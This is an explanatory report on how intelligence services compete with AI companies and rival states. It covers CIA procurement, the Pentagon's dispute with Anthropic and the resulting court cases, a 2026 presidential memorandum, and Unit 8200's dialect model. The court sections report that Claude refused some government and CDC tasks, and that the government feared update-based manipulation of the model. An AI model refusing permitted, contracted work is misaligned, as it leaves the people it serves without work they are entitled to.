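# Intelligence agencies and advanced AI: competition with private companies and rival states

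## Why intelligence services say they must keep up in AI

Intelligence services are state bodies that collect and analyse secret information or act covertly. Private companies make the strongest known artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to them around the world. Heads of intelligence services, and people who have studied or advised them, conclude that the services must keep pace with both these companies and the services of rival states.

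In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, analyses intelligence of every kind and carries out covert operations for the president. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees both, along with the other members of the US Intelligence Community. Its director heads that community and, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page, is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. Britain's GCHQ and Israel's Unit 8200 do roughly the same work as the NSA. Unit 8200 is part of Israeli military intelligence and draws heavily on young conscripts. China's Ministry of State Security spies abroad, hunts spies at home and protects the Communist Party's rule, jobs that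 Western countries usually divide among several agencies.

Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend private capital on data centres, train general-purpose AI models that are among the best in the world, and sell their use to the public. No intelligence service is publicly known to do this. But the services have things that the companies lack, above all secret data and the legal power to intercept and hack.

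A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with enough compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. Companies that develop frontier models mostly keep the weights of their best models private. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it is called an open-weight model. Anyone, including a hostile intelligence service, can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps.

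Intelligence services do their sensitive work on secret networks, which are government computer networks that are allowed to carry classified information and are not connected to the public internet. If a model runs only in a company's ordinary data centre, the services cannot use it for that work until someone installs a copy on a secret network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

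### How the lead passed from the state to industry

Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, opens her *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spy vs. AI* with the story of the U-2 spy plane. In the early 1950s, the United States knew little about Soviet forces. It relied on old German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War, and its own surveillance could no longer get into closed Soviet airspace. The government responded with the U-2, a high-flying plane that within a few years was bringing back the pictures it needed and that later photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Neuberger argues that the country is at a similar point now and should again draw on its private sector to outdo its adversaries.

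The U-2 is only a loose parallel for frontier AI. Lockheed, a private company, built the plane to the CIA's order, and the government decided who could have one. AI companies, by contrast, build frontier models whether or not any intelligence service wants them. An intelligence service is one of their millions of customers, and a difficult one to serve.

Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who has long studied the failures of American intelligence, describes the reversal more fully in *I Spy a Problem* (2023). During the Cold War, government bodies invented the internet and GPS, which companies later commercialised. Nuclear technology was secret from the start and stayed so. In 1960 the CORONA satellite delivered the first American pictures of the Soviet Union from space, and for years afterwards only a superpower could obtain such images. Today private firms with foreign investors,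 multinational workforces and customers around the world develop most new technology. Companies now sell satellite images sharp enough to show manhole covers, and some can photograph the same place several times a day.

Zegart argues that intelligence services are losing their relative advantage because so many others can now see and compute things that only the services once could. The services' own instruments may be better than ever, and she sees this decline despite a 49 per cent rise in American intelligence spending, after inflation, between 2001 and 2022.

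### The argument and its premises

Reduced to its parts, the case for keeping up runs as follows:

- AI changes the work of intelligence: collection, analysis, hacking and codebreaking.
- Rival states will use it for that work.
- A service that lags will miss what is coming, or rivals will penetrate it.
- Therefore a service must match both the companies and its rivals.

Everything above the "therefore" is empirical. Evidence could show it to be true or false, and the evidence is uneven.

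The simplest argument for keeping up concerns analysis. Services now face far more material than people can read, much of it public, and language models process text quickly. On war, the American services went further in the annual threat assessment that ODNI published in March 2026. They found that AI had already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. The argument about codebreaking has less support. Zegart's 2023 reference to a technology that might one day unlock most of the world's encryption was about quantum computing, not AI.

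The same assessment named China as "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme of the document. The assessment is good evidence of China's national ambition, but weaker evidence of how its Ministry of State Security uses AI day to day.

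The prediction that a lagging service will suffer for it is the hardest part of the argument to test. Zegart warns that intelligence failures are often public while successes are often secret, so outsiders see a skewed sample. A comparison of two services that differ only in their AI would settle the question, but nobody can run one.

The premises also leave out companies, which appear in the conclusion. The missing premise is presumably that the best models are commercial products, so a service that falls behind industry also falls behind any rival that can buy, copy or steal its models. Whether that is true is again an empirical question, and the answer depends on how well the companies guard their models.

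The premises alone don't show that intelligence agencies must keep up. A government could also try to keep a dangerous technology from a rival, or seek an agreement that slows everyone down. American officials try both to match rivals and to deny them the technology. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Jay Clayton, now Director of National Intelligence, promised before his confirmation to work to ensure that adversaries "cannot use advanced AI models" to undermine US national security. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in a September television interview he called the technology a "national security issue" and argued against a pause, saying other countries would carry on.

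### Who makes the claim

More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Zegart warned in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), that the American services risked failure if they could not adopt AI and other new technologies successfully. She argued that the huge volume of open data from phones, the internet and commercial satellites had turned intelligence from a contest between superpowers into one that many could enter. She wanted AI to help human analysts and did not expect it to replace them.

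The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, repeated the warning in April 2024. It predicted that without generative AI the services would risk "surprise, intelligence failure, and even an attrition of its importance", as quoted in Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel*. The services could lose importance because a president who gets better answers elsewhere may stop asking them. Later that year, President Biden's national security adviser added speed as a reason to keep up. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, told students at a US war college that the frontier of AI was advancing faster than that of other technologies. Neuberger set the most demanding goal in her essay. She wanted the United States to be the first to benefit from AI, the first to protect itself against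 enemies who use it, and the first to use it in line with the laws and values of a democracy.

The heads of the services have since made this argument in stronger language. On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that he and the president's advisers had discussed frontier models, and that it was fair to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He said the CIA "must excel" in AI and had to master new technology better than its adversaries. He named emerging technologies and China as his joint top priorities.

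Ratcliffe did not say which AI capabilities he was comparing to nuclear weapons, and the comparison fits his own programme badly. States made nuclear weapons, kept them secret and never put them on sale, whereas Ratcliffe told the audience at a cloud-computing company's trade event that the CIA was working to buy technology from private firms faster. Taken literally, the comparison is a reason for the state to control AI companies. Two and a half weeks before he spoke, the US government had used an export control to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* interpreted his remark as a tacit defence of that hard line.

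*Statement of Jay Clayton* (Clayton, 2026), given to senators in July, described the mission of his new office as supplying "timely, objective, and independent" intelligence and did not mention AI. By early October Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer by background, also headed President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). He said coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, while coming first would leave the country better able to deal with them. On 16 October he named the competitors as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying, "We need to stay ahead of them."

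All of these people have a stake in the argument. Directors argue for their services' tools and authority, and a think tank backed by a technology investor can be expected to favour technology. They may still be right, and they may know things from secret reporting that they cannot cite, but their public statements are mostly assertions about the future, with few examples.

### Three things that "match" can mean

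The demand that an intelligence service "match" companies and rival states covers three different aims. The first is building a model of its own that equals the companies' best. This takes compute, researchers and money on the companies' scale for each new generation of models. The second is getting access to somebody else's frontier model soon after it appears, for the service's own purposes and on its own secret networks. This depends on contracts, security checks and a company that will sell on terms the service accepts. The third is finding out what other people's models can do, whether they come from an American company or a Chinese laboratory. This takes skilled testers and, if the maker has not released the model, either the maker's cooperation or espionage.

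A service can have any one of these without the others. For example, it may use a model every day but know little about where the model fails. It may download a rival's open-weight model and learn exactly what it can do, but never use it.

Ratcliffe wants access to companies' technology. He said that before he took office, the CIA needed up to 24 months on average to acquire new technology for the whole agency, and then at least nine more for a security assessment. The process often took three years or longer, by which time the technology was out of date. He wants to complete most acquisitions within six months, and he reported nearly 400 in half a year, along with a new office that gives companies a single point of contact. He did not say how many of the 400 involved AI, or whether the six months include the security assessment. He also did not suggest that the CIA should train a frontier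 model.

Clayton wants talks between government and industry to be so candid that "at each step we make, the government is informed", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). To understand what companies tell it, the government needs people who can test a model as well as read the company's account of it.

When Clayton talks about being first, however, he means the country, and a country's lead in AI does not necessarily extend to its intelligence services. An American company can lead the world while the CIA waits three years for a contract. Conversely, a service in a country with no frontier AI company may buy or download a good model and use it well.

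### Does the best model matter?

Some people who want the services to move faster doubt that model quality matters much. The Cipher Brief made this argument about armed forces in June 2026. It cited estimates that the best open Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and that armies take years to absorb a new technology and turn it into an advantage, which would make a lead of months worth very little. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in an interview with the outlet that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to existing systems and is willing to rely on them in real work. He said most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. Civilian figures also show that a country can lead in models and lag in using them. The Stanford AI Index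 for 2026 ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent for Singapore.

In January 2000 the CIA watched a secret al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and learned the full name and passport number of one participant, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he held an American visa. By March it knew that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had already entered the United States. Fifty to sixty CIA officials had access to this information, but for a year and a half nobody put the two men on the State Department's watchlist or alerted the FBI. On 11 September 2001 both were in the group that flew an airliner into the Pentagon. According to Zegart, the CIA had never routinely watchlisted suspected terrorists, and one officer told investigators that he did not think it was the agency's job. She counts 23 such missed opportunities at the CIA and the FBI and attributes all of them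 to organisational weaknesses. Software that searched all the files for people like al-Mihdhar might have raised an alarm, but CIA staff would still have had to see acting on it as their job.

Defenders of the claim can grant much of this. A service must obtain a model before it can absorb it, and Ratcliffe's own plans include standardising the CIA's data and training its officers as well as faster purchasing. The defenders' better answer is that "good enough" depends on the task. Last year's model may be enough for summarising foreign newspapers. But hacking is a contest, and a somewhat stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses in a network the other side believes is safe. An army needs years to refit its equipment, but hackers already work in software and could take up a new model in weeks. Ratcliffe and Clayton have not argued the point in this detail, and it holds only if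 successive models differ that much at hacking, which testers can measure.

A service that settles for a model that is "good enough" against China's still has to judge how good China's models are. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

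## Companies' models on secret networks: the CIA and the dispute with Anthropic

The CIA's director wants to buy companies' technology faster. But after the agency buys a model for secret work, someone still has to install it on a network that the model's maker cannot reach.

### How a commercial model gets onto a secret network

A company's model can be put on a secret network in two ways. The developer can give the weights to the agency or a cleared contractor, which runs them on its own servers. Or a cloud company can build a sealed copy of its ordinary service for the government, in data centres with no internet connection, and have its cleared staff install the model there. Analysts then query the model much as a business customer would, but nothing leaves the secret network. Anthropic's model, Claude, reached the Defense Department through partner companies' platforms. Since March 2025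 the department has used Claude Gov, a separate line of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers.

Officials have to approve both the supplier and the system. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. This clearance allows a company to support classified projects. A company does not have to repeat the vetting for each model. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. A secret network needs a further approval, in which an official reviews the security tests and accepts the remaining risk.

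The model then needs documents to work on, because it was trained mostly on public text and learned nothing about the agency's files. Engineers can connect it to a search system without changing its weights. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds relevant documents that the analyst is cleared to read and copies passages from them into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages. At the Pentagon, Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and other data that the software company Palantir operates, according to the BBC report *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline.

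A company can replace the public version of a model overnight, but on a secret network the old version keeps running until staff bring in the new one, test it and approve it. The network's isolation also keeps the developer from seeing how the model is used. The District Court found that Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses Claude. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's rules on what the department may do with Claude are therefore only contract terms, which the company has no technical means to enforce.

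### What a delay costs

A common measure of progress in AI is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and a model reaches the secret network *d* months after its public release. The service's best model is then the one that was newest *d* months ago, and its horizon is 2^(−d/4) times the current best model's. The table also gives the result for a doubling time of seven months. The last column assumes the newest model can do 16-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every four months.

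| Delay | Share of newest model's horizon, doubling every 4 months | Same, doubling every 7 months | Horizon of the late model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 74% | 9.5 hours |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% | 5.7 hours |
| 9 months | 21% | 41% | 3.4 hours |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% | 2 hours |

The doubling time is an estimate from past models, mostly on software tasks, and the delays are illustrative. The closest reported figure is Ratcliffe's nine months or more for a CIA security assessment of technology in general. An agency that already has a contract with an AI company may approve that company's next model much faster. If a frontier model took nine months to assess, the CIA would start using it when its horizon was about a fifth of the newest model's. Ratcliffe's target of six months would raise that to about a third.

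These figures apply to the day of installation, when the gap is smallest. If approval takes three months and the agency installs a new model every six months, each model is three months old when installed and nine months old when replaced. Over that time, its relative horizon falls from 59 to 21 per cent.

A model with a fifth of the time horizon does slightly worse on short tasks and much worse on the long ones that an agent has to finish alone, so the amount of work it can do does not fall in proportion to its horizon.

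### What the CIA says it has done

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a rare public account of the agency's use of AI in a speech on 9 April 2026. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The projects tested AI on tasks such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on Politico's account of the speech.

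Ellis said the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software over the next few years. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. They would also sort incoming material and point out trends for a human to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. That is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are the conclusions of an intelligence report. An analyst who receives a fluent draft may do less of the thinking. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years, with the AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

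These claims all come from the CIA itself. The agency has published no results from the 300 projects, such as error rates, comparisons with reports that people wrote, or the number of projects that moved from trial to daily use. It is also unclear how significant the first AI-generated report was. The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous", while Defense One says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. It could have been a summary of foreign news or an assessment that reached the president.

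Ellis also said the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, including how China and other adversaries use advanced AI. The agency had also turned its Center for Cyber Intelligence, which The Decoder says oversees its covert hacking, into a full mission centre. Ellis said, "The battle of cybersecurity will be a battle of artificial intelligence."

Defense One quotes him as refusing to let "the whims of a single company" limit the CIA's work with AI. He said the agency was looking to buy from several companies. He did not name the company he was criticizing, but by then the government had spent six weeks trying to remove Anthropic as a supplier.

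### Two limits and a deadline

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing by Harris and Cho for the Congressional Research Service. A year later, it was one of four American AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the department already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some kinds of intelligence collection. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but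 kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, which a model can join into a detailed profile in seconds. The company also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

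Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

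Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company, including non-military business. He gave the department itself six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. A day later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and according to the BBC's sources the department used Claude in its operations there.

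The government normally applies the supply chain label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The law targets suppliers through whom someone could sabotage or manipulate a government system. Hegseth's department argued in a four-page memorandum from Michael that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" showed that it could not be trusted.

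### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the designation under one of them on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that her order left the Pentagon free to do so.

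The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, which rests on a government purchasing law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war, and sided with the government. When the same court heard the full case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

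Meanwhile the department was removing Claude. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reports. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory pressed its contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their systems by 1 September, almost a month before the department's own deadline, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

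Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, five days before the laboratory's deadline. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its central technical argument. Both sides accepted that Anthropic has no back door into a model that runs on a national security system, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, and the judge saw little sign that the distrust was real. Just after the designation, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and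 told it "we are very close here". By August officials were discussing sensitive work with the company on its new model, Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the same department, had kept using Anthropic's models.

A few days later Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports. The second designation was still in force, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated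 Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts agreed more about the technology than their rulings suggest. In Washington, too, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates that behave differently, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority also cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed the problem. Judge Lin's order describes a similar refusal in 2025, when Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

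The majority's point about training is sound, but it also applies to OpenAI and Google, which train their models and teach them to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed in having openly declined certain work. That gives a customer a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly alter a product it had agreed to supply.

The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, for analysis and intelligence gathering as well as operations against Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had reported the plan to move quickly to other companies' frontier models, with versions tuned for the military. The move still took longer than Hegseth had ordered. Lauren Kahn, a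 former defence official, told the BBC the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play". A service with several contracts can still depend on one supplier if it has built its tools around that supplier's model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the two judges interpreted a law about hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the case continues, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.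 The appeals court's ruling does not apply to the rest of the federal government, including the CIA.

Michael has since described the disagreement in broader terms. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company bars its software from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The record in the California case shows only the two limits, and Claude supported American operations against Iran for months. Michael may have had other terms of service in mind, but the two sides had not argued over those in February.

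### What Memorandum 11 requires

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump made part of the department's position policy for all the services by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the Defense Department, the Intelligence Community (including the CIA and the NSA) and other agencies with a national security role.

The memorandum required the heads of these agencies to revise their purchasing rules within 120 days, by early October, so that they could quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Having several suppliers also gives an agency an alternative if one withdraws or loses its approval. But each model needs its own tests and its own links to the agency's documents,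 so using several vendors can add to the work that delays models. The memorandum's shared exchanges, from which agencies could get models and data on several secure networks, are meant to reduce that work.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". An isolated copy of a model already meets much of this requirement, because its maker cannot switch it off from outside. The clause matters more when a service runs in a company's own data centre, or when an agency installs an update.

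The memorandum does not expressly forbid companies from limiting how their models are used, and it does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* takes this to mean companies that repeatedly restrict government use. That reading is plausible so soon after the break with Anthropic, but an agency could also read the text more narrowly and accept a supplier's limits as long as the supplier cannot shut the system down. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may settle such questions.

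Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, the occasion for Jake Sullivan's speech at the war college. According to Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and a contributor to the Council's analysis, the Biden framework sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing and sought shared international norms. The new policy moves testing inside the national security agencies. Three days before signing the new memorandum, Trump had also given the NSA a role in testing companies' models under Executive Order 14409. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

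In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He still bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. EPIC, a civil liberties group, dismisses such assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). As is standard for presidential directives, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so it gives Americans who suspect unlawful surveillance no new legal recourse.

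### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that intelligence services answer to an elected president, to Congress, which controls their money, and to courts, which can stop unlawful acts, while a company's executives answer to its owners. No service would let the maker of its radios decide which conversations it may intercept. If Anthropic may rule out one lawful use, another supplier may rule out a different one, and a service could discover in the middle of an operation that its tools will not do the job. The danger grows as models act for longer without supervision, because a refusal halfway through a task can do more harm than one at the start.

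Anthropic's best argument is that it never asked to decide operations. It offered a product on terms that both sides knew, and the department could have bought another. On weapons, Anthropic also knows things a commander doesn't, because it has seen how Claude fails in tests. A maker of aircraft parts can likewise state a maximum load without taking control of air force operations. And "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the agency interprets the law itself, in secret, for a technology that lawmakers did not foresee. The people under surveillance may never find out, and so may never be able to challenge that interpretation in court.

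The limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance call for different answers. If the concern about autonomous weapons is reliability, the parties could agree on a test and drop the limit once a model passes it, but no test can settle how much a government should know about its own citizens. On that question, Anthropic has a stronger case for criticizing the law than for claiming the authority to decide, since it is not an elected body. Its limit would also do little against a dishonest customer, because the company cannot see what happens on the secret network. Hegseth's word "veto" therefore exaggerates the power of a contract term. A refusal trained into the model's weights would have more power, but the department can protect itself by testing each new version before installing it, though this would lengthen the delay before the version can be used.

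OpenAI, whose tools some military departments have since adopted more widely, sets limits similar to Anthropic's. The principles it published in July exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. It says that its Pentagon contracts contain these limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the limits bind the Pentagon as OpenAI describes, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI much of what it refused from Anthropic. It may have done so because the exact wording differed, or because OpenAI was more accommodating, writing that a company's role is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

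Nguyen argues that the executive should not set the limits on domestic surveillance by itself, and he wants Congress to write the ban into the coming defence and intelligence bills. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A statute would apply to any model an intelligence service used, whether a company supplied it or the service built it.

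## Unit 8200: a service that trained its own language model

Israel's Unit 8200 is the best-documented case of an intelligence service that trained its own language model. In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of the project. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The unit was training it on millions of Arabic conversations obtained by spying on Palestinians in the occupied territories. The finished chatbot was meant to answer officers' questions about particular people. Training was still going on in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had used the model.

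Much of the story comes from anonymous sources, but one intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who introduced himself as the project's leader, had described it openly in a little-noticed lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024.

### Why the unit built a model

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the military set up a team to find intelligence uses for the technology. Sayedoff recalled that the team's first idea was to replace all intelligence officers with AI agents, which would reread all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. The team made little progress. Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, but OpenAI refused and also would not let the unit build the model into its offline system.

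Despite OpenAI's refusal, the unit could have run an open-weight model on its own network. Sayedoff said it also trained its own model because existing ones could process only standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers and official documents. People speak in dialects, which they rarely write down at length. The standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions of a simple sentence may have no words in common. The unit wanted a model for what Sayedoff called "the dialects that hate us". These were Palestinian and Lebanese Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 created AI language learning tool from intercepted Palestinian Arabic comms*, and the unit also taught the model the military vocabulary of armed groups.

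Public tests support a weaker version of Sayedoff's claim. For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had translators put 3,135 multiple-choice questions into five dialects, including Syrian, which is closely related to Palestinian. The 19 open-weight models they tested did consistently worse in the dialects than in standard Arabic. However, all 19 were small, with at most 13 billion weights.

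*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024) tested larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on eight dialects, one of them Palestinian. The models understood dialect better than they produced it. They could write it fluently but tended to answer in standard Arabic, and the researchers partly blamed the last stages of training, which rely mostly on formal text. An eavesdropper needs a model to understand dialect far more than to write it, so by late 2024 the commercial models' main weakness in dialect mattered little to Unit 8200. Sayedoff may still have been right about the models of early 2023. The test also drew partly on travel phrases, tweets and song lyrics, which are easier to understand than a bad recording of two cousins who use nicknames.

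### From nothing, from an open model, or by fine-tuning

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. For a text of N tokens, training tries to make this average as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given 25 per cent adds 2 to the sum, and one given 50 per cent adds 1. The training software works out how each weight affected L, shifts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to more text.

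A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn grammar, facts and any reasoning ability from its training text. A large model needs tens to hundreds of trillions of words, according to *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*, an analysis from INSS, a Tel Aviv think tank. Continued training applies the same procedure to new text but starts with the weights of an existing open-weight model. The model keeps much of its general ability while it learns a new language or subject, although the new text can displace some old skills. Fine-tuning in the usual sense needs far less material. Developers show a trained model examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers, which changes its responses more than its knowledge.

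People use the terms "fine-tuning" and "continued training" loosely. DictaLM 2.0 is an open model that its developers adapted to Hebrew with about 50 billion Hebrew words. INSS describes this work as fine-tuning, but at that scale it was continued training.

Unit 8200's dataset contained about 100 billion words of Arabic, according to one of the investigation's sources. That is twice the DictaLM figure and far more than fine-tuning needs, but at most 1 per cent of INSS's figure for a large model trained from scratch. The kind of text the unit wanted also suggests that it did more than fine-tune a model. A security source told the reporters that a call in which someone says he is waiting outside the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for the model. Any real speech helps a model learn to predict the next word, whereas fine-tuning requires examples of good answers.

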